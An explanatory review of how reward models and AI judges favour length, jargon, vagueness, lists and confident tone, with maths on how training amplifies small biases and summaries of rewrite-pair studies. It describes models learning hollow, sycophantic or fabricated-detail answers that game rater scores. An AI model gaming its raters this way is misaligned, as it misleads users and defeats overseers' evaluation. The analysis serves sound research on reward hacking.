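# Reward-model and AI-judge preferences for profound-sounding style in open-ended answers

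## How preferences become scores, and what counts as sounding profound

Language models write text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Their developers need to know which answers are good, both to train new models and to compare finished ones, but many questions have no answer key. For those questions, developers rely on raters (people and, increasingly, other models) to score answers or pick the better of two.

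*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) lists length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness among the features that automatic raters may reward at the expense of substance. The damage is limited on arithmetic questions, because someone can check the answer. On questions about meaning, ethics or literature, the rater's preference is the entire grade, so a model trained on it might learn to write answers that sound deep but have little substance.

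### Scores from comparisons

A base model is a language model that has had only its first training, on a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about senators, executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

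Preference training is a large part of that further training. The term covers any method that trains a language model to produce answers raters prefer, and the best-known one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the base model on sample questions and answers, so that it replies instead of rambling. They then collect comparisons: one question, two answers, and a record of which answer a labeller chose. From the comparisons they train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number. In the last step the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.)

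Labellers supply choices, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose answer 1 scores 2.4 and answer 2 scores 1.4. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 comes to 0.73, so the formula predicts that labellers will pick answer 1 about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts: add ten points to both scores and the prediction stays where it was. A score of 2.4 therefore has no meaning by itself.

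Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the labeller chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose answer 1 and 1.31 if the labeller chose answer 2, so a surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one. The calculation does not use the labeller's reasons, so any property of the text that helps to predict choices can raise the score, whether it is the soundness of an argument or the number of paragraphs. If labellers picked the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the best-fitting score gap under the same formula would be about 0.2 points in favour of the longer answer.

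The chosen answer need not be good either. Lambert points out that it only has to be better than the other answer shown, and both may be wrong.

Developers use reward models to select answers as well as to train language models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers to the same question, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. The reward model's preferences therefore affect what people read even though the language model itself doesn't change.

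### Judges and written criteria

An AI judge is a general language model prompted to rate answers. It receives the question and one or two answers, and returns a score or a verdict. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, which lists factors to consider such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Later, the prompt instructs the judge not to let length influence the result. These instructions can conflict, since more detail usually takes more words.

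Successors to MT-Bench, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, rank models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers. Both now have versions that correct for style. According to *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), the adjusted AlpacaEval corrects for length, and the adjusted Arena-Hard corrects for length, headings, lists and bold text. These corrections reflect a belief that such features influence the judges.

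AI judges are now also used in training, where they label comparisons or replace the reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such a replacement. The developers use rules or test programs to check answers that can be verified that way. For all other answers, they dropped the conventional reward model and have the model being trained grade answers using rubrics.

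A rubric is a written list of criteria that a rater uses to score an answer one criterion at a time. In the formula from *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the judge scores the answer on each criterion, and a program computes the reward as a weighted sum of those scores. Rubrics are attractive because a person can read the criteria, which is impossible with a reward model's single number.

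A rubric makes the grading standard visible, but it doesn't by itself keep style out of the grade. The prompt for generating criteria in *R2-Write* (2026), a paper on training models for open-ended writing, defines depth as "Level of detail and thoroughness" and insight as non-obvious perspectives and understanding. Under the first definition, an answer can become deeper by becoming longer. The second leaves the judge to decide what is non-obvious. Insight can also carry a lot of weight. In *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, the rubric for an analytical question about a folding iPhone gives insight 0.34 of the total, more than any of the three other criteria.

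### Questions with and without a check

"Who is the president of the United States?" is a checkable question because a procedure can test the reply, in this case by comparing it with a known name. For other checkable questions, the procedure might be a calculation, a program run or a formal proof. Lambert contrasts the president question with a request he gave two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. In one poem, written in tidy rhyme, the fish chases sunlight and dreams. The other plays on the fish's supposed three-second memory. The request is a preference-only question because readers can argue about which poem is better, but no procedure can test it. A developer who wants to train on the two poems has to grade them using a person's or a model's preference.

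Disagreement between raters is a poor guide to whether a question is subjective, because people also disagree about plain facts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, therefore use the term "subjectivity" only where no single judgement is objectively correct. They had 21 AI judges compare pairs of answers, both overall and on separate qualities such as clarity and specificity. The 19 judges in the analysis split 8 to 11 over which of two replies about home workouts was better. Yet all 19 rated the second reply more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight rated the first more insightful.

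This is only one pair, and the first reply may well have deserved its credit. But it shows that an AI judge can credit one answer for insight and another for specificity, so an answer with few specific claims can still be rated insightful.

### Profound-sounding style and hollow depth

Profound-sounding style, as the term is used here, has four features, all considered apart from what the answer says.

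The first feature is length, meaning more words than the content needs. Bharadwaj and colleagues expand a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise to 41 words, replacing stronger muscles with "muscular fortification through resistance training". Their long version also adds a few details, such as 30 minutes a day, which shows how hard it is to change length alone. The second is abstract or technical vocabulary. In another pair, they rewrite the claim that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure as "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The third is a confident tone, which means making assertions without hedges or evidence, often using words like "ultimately" and "truly". The fourth is balanced-seeming structure, which sets considerations against each other in matching phrases, whether or not the writer goes on to weigh them. The list formatting that Bharadwaj and colleagues study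 is similar, because readers notice its orderliness before they read the text.

Hollow depth describes the content of writing that seems insightful but makes few specific claims, or none that survive a close reading. Most hollow writing is less extreme than pseudo-profound statements, which are grammatical sentences that researchers write to sound deep but have no definite meaning.

An invented illustration may help. The question is whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died. A short, concrete answer might run:

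> Usually, yes, but the promise has limits. Suppose you told your father you would never sell his house, and the repairs would now bankrupt you. Selling it would be right, because he wanted the house to keep you secure and it no longer does. If you only want the money for a nicer car, the promise still holds.

And a profound-sounding version, also invented:

> A promise to the dead occupies a singular moral space, where fidelity and freedom stand in irreducible tension. On the one hand, it binds us to those who shaped us; on the other, it summons us to honour the unfolding reality of our own lives. Ultimately, the deeper question is not whether we keep the promise but how the promise keeps us. True integrity lies in navigating this dialectic of memory and agency with reverence and authenticity.

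The second answer is over 40% longer and shows all four features, but it has less substance. The first answer gives a verdict, an exception and a reason for the exception, which is that keeping the promise would now defeat its purpose. A reader could dispute that reason, for instance by arguing that the father's wish counts even when it ruins his child. The second answer contains very little to dispute, and both the daughter who sold the house and the brother who wanted to keep it could agree with it.

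### False, vague and ornate answers

People who complain about empty AI prose often confuse falsehood, vagueness and ornateness, which call for different evidence. In response to the exercise question, an answer claiming that regular exercise permanently raises resting blood pressure would be false. "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being", an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, is true but vague, because it gives no mechanism or amount. The sentence about hemodynamic homeostasis is merely ornate, since a patient reader with a medical dictionary can recover roughly what the plain version said.

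The promise answer could also be ornate without harm. "The obligation ordinarily survives the promisee, but lapses where performance would defeat the purpose for which he sought it" is stiff and lawyerly, but it keeps the plain answer's central claim. An experiment in which raters prefer jargon with the content held constant therefore shows that they like ornate writing, but doesn't establish that they reward empty answers.

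*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of bullshit. Empty rhetoric is flowery language that adds no substance, such as a line about a red car that "combines style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Paltering misleads with literal truths, as when a seller mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its risks. An unverified claim is a confident assertion without support. Empty rhetoric and weasel words come close to hollow depth, while paltering can be specific. The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech produced with indifference to its truth. To measure that indifference, Liang and colleagues compare the probability a model assigns to a statement being true with what the model then asserts. This comparison requires a definite assertion, and hollow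 answers contain few of them.

Readers also find it hard to agree on whether a text is empty. Liang and colleagues asked people to label texts for these faults, in two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants. Agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. An AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. So some cases are clear, but many are not, and one reader's opinion that an answer is hollow is weak evidence. Comparing two versions that differ in a known way gives better evidence, because the result does not depend on anyone's judgment of emptiness.

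Three things must be true for the raters' preference for profound-sounding style to fully explain why models write hollow answers to preference-only questions. The preference must be strong enough to change how a model writes once training acts on it. It must also reduce the answers' content, rather than just make them more ornate. And the base model must not already have the habit from the sermons, book jackets and commencement speeches in its training data. If any of these is false, part of the explanation has to come from elsewhere: from pretraining, from a model's failure to understand the question, or from the absence of any check that would have caught the emptiness.

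## When a small preference can change how a model writes

A reward model may favour ornate answers only slightly. How much that matters depends on how far training moves the language model toward high scores. Developers usually limit the movement, because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, meaning the language model as it was before this stage of training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the most common goal, which is to maximise

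average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the trained model writes, take the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer has become, then average over answers. The number β sets the price of drift. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets it go further for the same gain in score. This goal has an exact solution:

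new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication, all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The 2022 paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the score as the evidence. An answer that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

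In the earlier example, labellers pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, which gives the longer one a lead of about 0.2 points. If the starting model writes the long and short versions equally often, then with β = 0.5 the long version's odds grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, and the trained model writes it 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^2, or about 7.4, and the trained model writes the long version 88% of the time, even though labellers preferred it only 55% of the time.

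The effect on the model's writing therefore depends on the size of the preference relative to β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, although it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Reward models differ in the scale of their scores, so a β from one experiment is of little use in interpreting another. Real training also stops before reaching the exact solution.

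### Substance and style in one score

Now let the score depend on two traits of an answer:

score = w × substance + b × style

Style here means profound-sounding style. We measure substance and style in standard deviations from their averages across the starting model's answers to a question, so each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. We also assume that the two are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The rater gives w points for each extra standard deviation of substance and b points for each extra standard deviation of style.

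In the starting model, the probability of an answer with substance s is proportional to exp(−s²/2). Training multiplies this by exp(ws/β), so the exponent becomes

−s²/2 + ws/β = −(s − w/β)²/2 + w²/(2β²)

The last term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves the original bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to w/β. Average substance therefore rises by w/β, and the same steps show that average style rises by b/β.

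If β = 0.5, b = 0.3 and w = 1, substance rises by 2.0 and style by 0.6. The average answer now has more substance than 98% of the starting model's answers, and few readers would mind that it is also somewhat grander. If w = 0.1 instead, substance rises by only 0.2, while style still rises by 0.6. The bias is the same in both cases, but substance accounts for 92% of the gain in score in the first and only 10% in the second. The second case doesn't need heavy training, since its drift is 0.2, about as much as best-of-N sampling produces by picking the better of two answers.

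Even so, the second model's answers contain slightly more substance than before. A bias toward style reduces substance only if improving one means giving up some of the other.

### When style displaces substance

They might compete because an answer has limited room, and a sentence about irreducible tension takes the place of an example. Or they might go together, as when a longer answer adds details along with its padding. Write ρ for the correlation between the two traits in the starting model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues derive the general result for correlated traits, which in this case gives

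change in substance = (w + ρb)/β

change in style = (b + ρw)/β

The table keeps β at 0.5 and b at 0.3.

| Weight on substance (w) | Correlation (ρ) | Change in substance | Change in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

With a correlation of −0.5 and w = 0.1, substance falls by 0.1 even though the rater likes it, because the small reward for substance is worth less than the style the model would have to give up. With the same correlation and w = 1, style falls instead, despite the rater's bias in its favour. The result therefore depends not only on the size of the bias, but also on how well the rater recognises substance and whether the starting model tends to trade one trait for the other.

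In this example, substance falls whenever w is below 0.15, whatever the value of β. A weaker penalty only makes the change larger.

The direction of the effect does not depend on bell curves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light training changes any trait in proportion to its covariance with the score among the starting model's answers. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so a trait that never varies among those answers can't change.

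One study used sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's mistaken belief, to test whether a gap in reward scores can change a model's behaviour. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on questions of that kind and less common on the rest. This supports the link between scores and behaviour, but sycophancy is much easier to recognise than hollowness.

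### Rising scores, falling quality

Researchers have often observed that as the penalty weakens, quality improves at first and then gets worse while the score keeps climbing. They call this over-optimisation. The linear model doesn't capture it, because each trait in that model moves steadily in one direction.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Its verdicts on pairs of answers served as training data for smaller reward models, and they then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores went on rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the drift, and a and c for constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

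best-of-N sampling: d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − c × log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. The drift penalty did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

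One proposed explanation is that if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. A straight-line score with a fixed w and b has no point at which it stops rewarding length.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, describes a model with three possible answers of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Each answer's score is 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × an irrelevant feature. If we assume that only the third answer has the feature, with a value of 1, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.82 at β = 0.1, because training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, but it is only 0.47 at β = 0.02, where the model writes the worst answer 86% of the time.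 A rater can therefore seem reliable on ordinary answers and still train a model to write a bad answer that was originally rare.

An imperfect score does not always lead to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks them all correctly. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens if errors are independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough. If very large errors are more common, a model can reach enormous scores with no gain in quality and almost no drift. The scores of the reward models they tested looked roughly normal, which gives some support to the bell curves above, but they doubted that real errors are independent of quality.

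Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With a weak penalty, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest models relied most on length.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that retraining the reward model between rounds also reduces over-optimisation, though the improvement levels off after about three rounds. More comparison data helps too, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

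All these experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth. If the gold model itself favoured profound-sounding prose, hollow answers that sounded profound would score well on both measures, and the curve would show no problem. Retraining on new verdicts from the same raters would not help either, because it would copy their taste more accurately. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

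In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, where quality can be judged only by preference. They trained a gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, trained smaller AI judges on its verdicts, and used those smaller judges to train writing models. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the writing models they trained reached a lower peak rating from the gold judge than models trained by judges that answered immediately. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is evidently a poor guide to how well the models it trains will write. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause of the lower ratings.

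Weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002 raised the peak gold rating in this experiment from 357 to 1,122. But in one setting, 94% of the writer's outputs at its highest-rated stage began with the same line. The gold judge compared stories for a single prompt, so it could not penalise a line for appearing in nearly every story.

### Four conditions for a sufficient explanation

To test whether the raters' taste fully explains hollow answers, researchers can check four conditions:

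1. Raters prefer the profound-sounding version of an answer when the content is the same.
2. They reward substance too weakly to offset that preference.
3. Training on their verdicts makes hollow writing more common.
4. Correcting the bias makes hollow writing less common, while the model's abilities stay the same.

The preference at equal content corresponds to b, which controlled rewrite pairs can measure. It could be positive or negative. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several newer reward models penalise wordy answers.

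To measure how much a rater rewards substance, researchers need a different experiment that holds style fixed and varies the quality of the content. Without it, they can't tell whether a measured bias of 0.3 belongs to the rater with w = 1, which trains a good model, or the one with w = 0.1. They also need to know whether style and substance trade off against each other in the starting model's answers.

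Measuring the effect of training requires a comparison with the starting model, which may already write hollow answers. An increase in hollow writing is easiest to see where someone can check the answers for accuracy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers grew by 86 words and used more legal jargon while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Preference-only questions have no accuracy figure, so a study needs another measure of substance that does not come from the same raters.

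Even if raters are biased and hollow writing increases during training, most of the increase could come from something else, such as the sample answers the model learned to imitate. Training again with the bias removed would help show how much of the increase the bias caused.

The requirement about abilities is needed because a correction can do other damage. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the training of a small Llama model, its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word pieces), but its accuracy on trivia questions also fell from 56% to 41%, and it expressed more confidence. They prove that no test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another trait, so researchers have to examine what the newly trained model writes. If it writes hollow answers half as often as before, the raters'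 bias accounts for about half of the problem, and the rest needs another explanation.

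## Controlled rewriting of answers: length, jargon, vagueness, lists and confidence

Ordinary comparisons can't show how much a rater rewards style alone. Long answers often contain more information, and people who use technical terms often know their subject, so a reward model that favours long or technical answers may be responding to that information or knowledge. To isolate style, researchers produce controlled rewrite pairs, which are two versions of one answer with the same content that differ in a single feature. If a rater consistently prefers one version, that feature is the likely reason.

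### How researchers make a pair

A language model usually does the rewriting, with an instruction such as to add jargon and change nothing else. It rarely follows the instruction exactly. It may also correct a typo or smooth a clumsy sentence, and the rater may reward those changes too. Suppose that the added jargon raises a reward model's score by 0.1 points and the accidental tidying raises it by 0.3. The rewritten version then scores 0.4 points higher than the original, which is four times the effect of the jargon.

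Bharadwaj and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice, a procedure called RATE. The first rewrite adds jargon to the original answer, and the second removes the jargon from the first. They then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Because the same model produced both rewrites, the tidying appears in both and cancels out, leaving the 0.1.

Comparing the two rewrites cancels only the changes they share. If removing the jargon also removes a fact worth 0.2 points, the gap is 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the extra 0.2 looks like a preference for jargon. The study's instructions make this error likely. For jargon, the first instruction is to use language suited to technical readers and the second is to use language a non-expert can easily follow, so the two versions are written for different readers.

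The vagueness pairs differ even more. The first instruction is to touch on many aspects "without providing enough detail about them", and the second is to give more depth on the most relevant aspect at about the same length. Because one version explains something that the other only mentions, this is closer to a test of how much raters reward substance than a test of style at equal content. Explaining hollow answers also requires knowing how much raters reward substance. In the paper's one full example, the vague version also has headings while the specific one is in plain paragraphs, so a preference for lists could account for some of the result.

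### People and raters on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, using 100 pairs of answers for each. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions all concerned language-technology research, where a vague answer is clearly worse. The study therefore provides no direct evidence of whether raters reward vagueness in answers about ethics or meaning.

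OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the answers and the rewrites. Four reward models and three AI judges rated them. The reward models were all trained on a public collection of comparisons from Skywork, and the AI judges were GPT-4o itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. For four of the features, these people were paid participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise, so those judges knew what the study was about.

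The results use two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the rater prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the rater disagrees with the human majority

A perfect rater would have a miscalibration of zero. Its skew should match people's skew, whatever that happens to be. These are the averages for the four reward models:

| Feature | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it | Miscalibration |
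|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about as often | about 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | above 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | about 41% |

Reward models chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time, so on average they did not favor it, but people rejected it in about four pairs out of five. A rater that picked jargon 47.5% of the time regardless of what people preferred would disagree with them on about 49% of pairs, and the reward models agreed with people no more often than such a rater would.

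For length and vagueness, the reward models leaned towards the worse version, but not overwhelmingly. Skew also ignores the size of each win. A version that scores 0.01 points higher counts as much as one that scores 5 points higher, so a skew of 60% can't be converted into b in the earlier formula.

The human verdicts on length are also unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random would score roughly 71% to 75%, depending on how often they called a tie. Agreement was 71.9% on length, compared with 77.3% on jargon and 85.7% on vagueness. People tended to prefer the shorter version, but they hardly agreed on which pairs were the exceptions, so some of the miscalibration on length is noise in the human labels.

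The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more sycophantic version much more often than the reward models did. The judges chose it in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

### What the reward models learned from their training data

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers had the feature in question, labellers had chosen the one with a list 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, the score differences that best fit these rates under the Bradley–Terry formula would be 0.64 points for lists and 0.18 for jargon.

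Labellers' apparent liking for jargon conflicts with the 20.9% in the experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs. Another plausible reason is that ordinary answers with jargon are often written by someone who knows the subject. A labeller may choose such an answer because it is correct, and the reward model then learns to favour jargon as well as correctness.

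They also measured how closely each feature tracked the choices in the rewrite pairs, using a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. The average across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, so people slightly avoided these features while the model favoured them. That difference in direction matters more than the difference in size, which the paper describes by calling the features nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's.

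If the training data taught the preference, different data should weaken it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

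Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. The 3-point fall for length was within the margin of error, as were small rises for lists and sycophancy. Before the extra training, the models chose lists about as often as people did. The training lowered their rate from 89.5% to about 80% of pairs, which points to a drawback of the method.

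Training on counterexamples may also have made the models choose jargon less often without making them better at identifying the jargon people liked. After training on counterexamples for length, vagueness and jargon together, the models chose jargon in about 23% of pairs, down from 47.5% and close to the human figure. Their disagreement with people fell by 15 points, but choosing jargon less often would have reduced it by about 14 points even if they had become no better at identifying which jargon people liked.

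### Searching for preferences nobody listed

Researchers chose the features discussed so far in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to search for other features. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, a newer reward model from the company whose data Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. It then topped the RewardBench 2 ranking.

The search starts with several answers to the same question and the reward model's score for each. The researchers reverse the scores, so that the highest-scoring answers appear to be the worst, and a language model proposes features that might explain them. The reversal makes the model more likely to propose undesirable features. Another model adds each feature to existing answers, changing as little else as possible. The program keeps the features that raise the reward most and that an AI judge, Claude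 Sonnet 4.5, prefers least. A language model then writes variations on these features, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but the judge, Claude, prefers the version without it. The researchers used Claude's preferences as a proxy for people's, but also removed by hand any candidate features that did not seem undesirable.

To save money, Wang and colleagues rewrote each answer only once and compared the rewrites with the originals, so any accidental improvements from rewriting remain in the comparison. They used rewriting models from three companies for the later tests, which guards against the quirks of any one model. It is also reassuring that the judge preferred the originals, because general tidying should have made the rewrites more attractive to it. Tidying could still explain part of the reward model's preference for the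 rewrites.

They ran the search on 20 topics and ended with 17 candidates from seven of them. Three came from questions about the model's own consciousness and experience:

- technical vocabulary from cognitive psychology
- short explanations in brackets after technical or abstract terms
- claims to learn continuously from interactions

The bracketed explanations come close to profound-sounding style. A model was asked whether it had a sense of self outside the chat, and replied that it was a computer program with no memory of past conversations. The rewritten answer added wording that sounds precise but tells the reader almost nothing, calling the model a "computer program (software algorithm)" and describing memory as "persistent recall".

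All 17 candidates passed a validation round that required both the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike to be statistically significant. Ten of them also met a stricter standard for both on a final set of new questions. The evidence for the other seven is therefore suggestive but weaker.

Ending an answer to a programming question with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points, whichever model did the rewriting. The phrase didn't qualify as a bias because the judge's results showed no preference for or against it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.9 corresponds to labellers choosing the answer with the phrase 71% of the time. But when Fein and colleagues ran three Skywork V2 models on RewardBench 2, the average gap between good and bad answers was between 3.7 and 20 points, so a polite ending can't rescue a bad answer there. It could decide between two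 answers that the reward model scores about equally on substance, which is more likely on a preference-only question.

The search also found a preference for invented evidence. On questions about events that never happened, one candidate feature was a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official. In one example, a model said it could not provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewritten version added a denial from an editor-in-chief called Jane Doe. Wang and colleagues then asked for specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. These raised the reward by an average of 2.5 points, but the judge preferred answers containing them in only 16% of pairs.

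This complicates the idea that reward models favour empty answers, because the invented details were specific enough for a reader to dispute. The reward model evidently could not detect that they were false, and rewarded them.

The search also included ethical dilemmas, creative writing and dream interpretation, among other topics, but no candidates from these topics survived. This is weak evidence against a bias on those topics, because the method could easily have missed one. The rewrites had to keep about the same length, style and tone, which rules out most of what makes an answer sound profound. The program would also have discarded the feature if Claude, like the reward model, preferred such writing.

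Some of the biases would probably have little effect in training. Skywork-V2-8B often preferred answers to political questions with three spaces between words, but none of the original answers had that spacing, so training would have nothing to amplify. By contrast, 13% of the original answers about consciousness already used psychological vocabulary.

### Hedged and direct answers

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confidence on questions with known answers, using the three Skywork V2 models, a reward model from the research institute AllenAI and an older one from 2023. The direct version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first and a hedged correct answer second. Among wrong answers, it should prefer the hedged one, which is less misleading.

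The reward models usually preferred the unhedged version of a wrong answer. The Llama-based Skywork V2 model preferred the hedged version on only 0.7% of school mathematics questions and 10% of questions from BigBench, a broad collection of reasoning tasks. The only exception across all models and datasets was AllenAI's model, which preferred the hedged version 63% of the time on one set of general knowledge questions.

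Hedging a correct answer also made the reward models more likely to choose a wrong answer stated directly. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The fall was 9 points for the oldest model and 23 to 31 for the newer ones.

The same Skywork model's preference for directness barely depended on whether it could identify the correct answer, which makes the preference hard to justify. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it could not.

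The answers are very short, so the hedge makes up much of the text. The hedge is also an admission of doubt, not a qualification such as "usually, but not if the repairs would bankrupt you". The experiment therefore shows a penalty for admitting doubt. It doesn't show whether emphatic language is preferred to plain directness, because the direct version isn't boastful.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested emphatic language in full-length answers. They took pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer, made the worse one more assertive and removed assertive language from the better one. Then they measured the share of each rater's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. It was only 6–7% for the two Skywork V2 models they tested. Among AI judges, it was 6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for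 Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge. They kept only pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice, so the better answer was probably quite easy to recognise, and a confident tone may matter more when the better answer is harder to identify.

### When longer answers lose points

Older reward models have a reputation for favoring long answers, and Fein and colleagues found this bias in a 2023 model. They gave each reward model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct (171 words on average) and one incorrect (184 words). The 2023 model picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. When they expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, the model picked them 83.7% of the time.

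All four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was longer. AllenAI's model fell from 81% to 56%, and the Skywork V2 models fell by 8 to 14 points. Their developers had selected the training data to prevent a preference for wordy answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. The reward models sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

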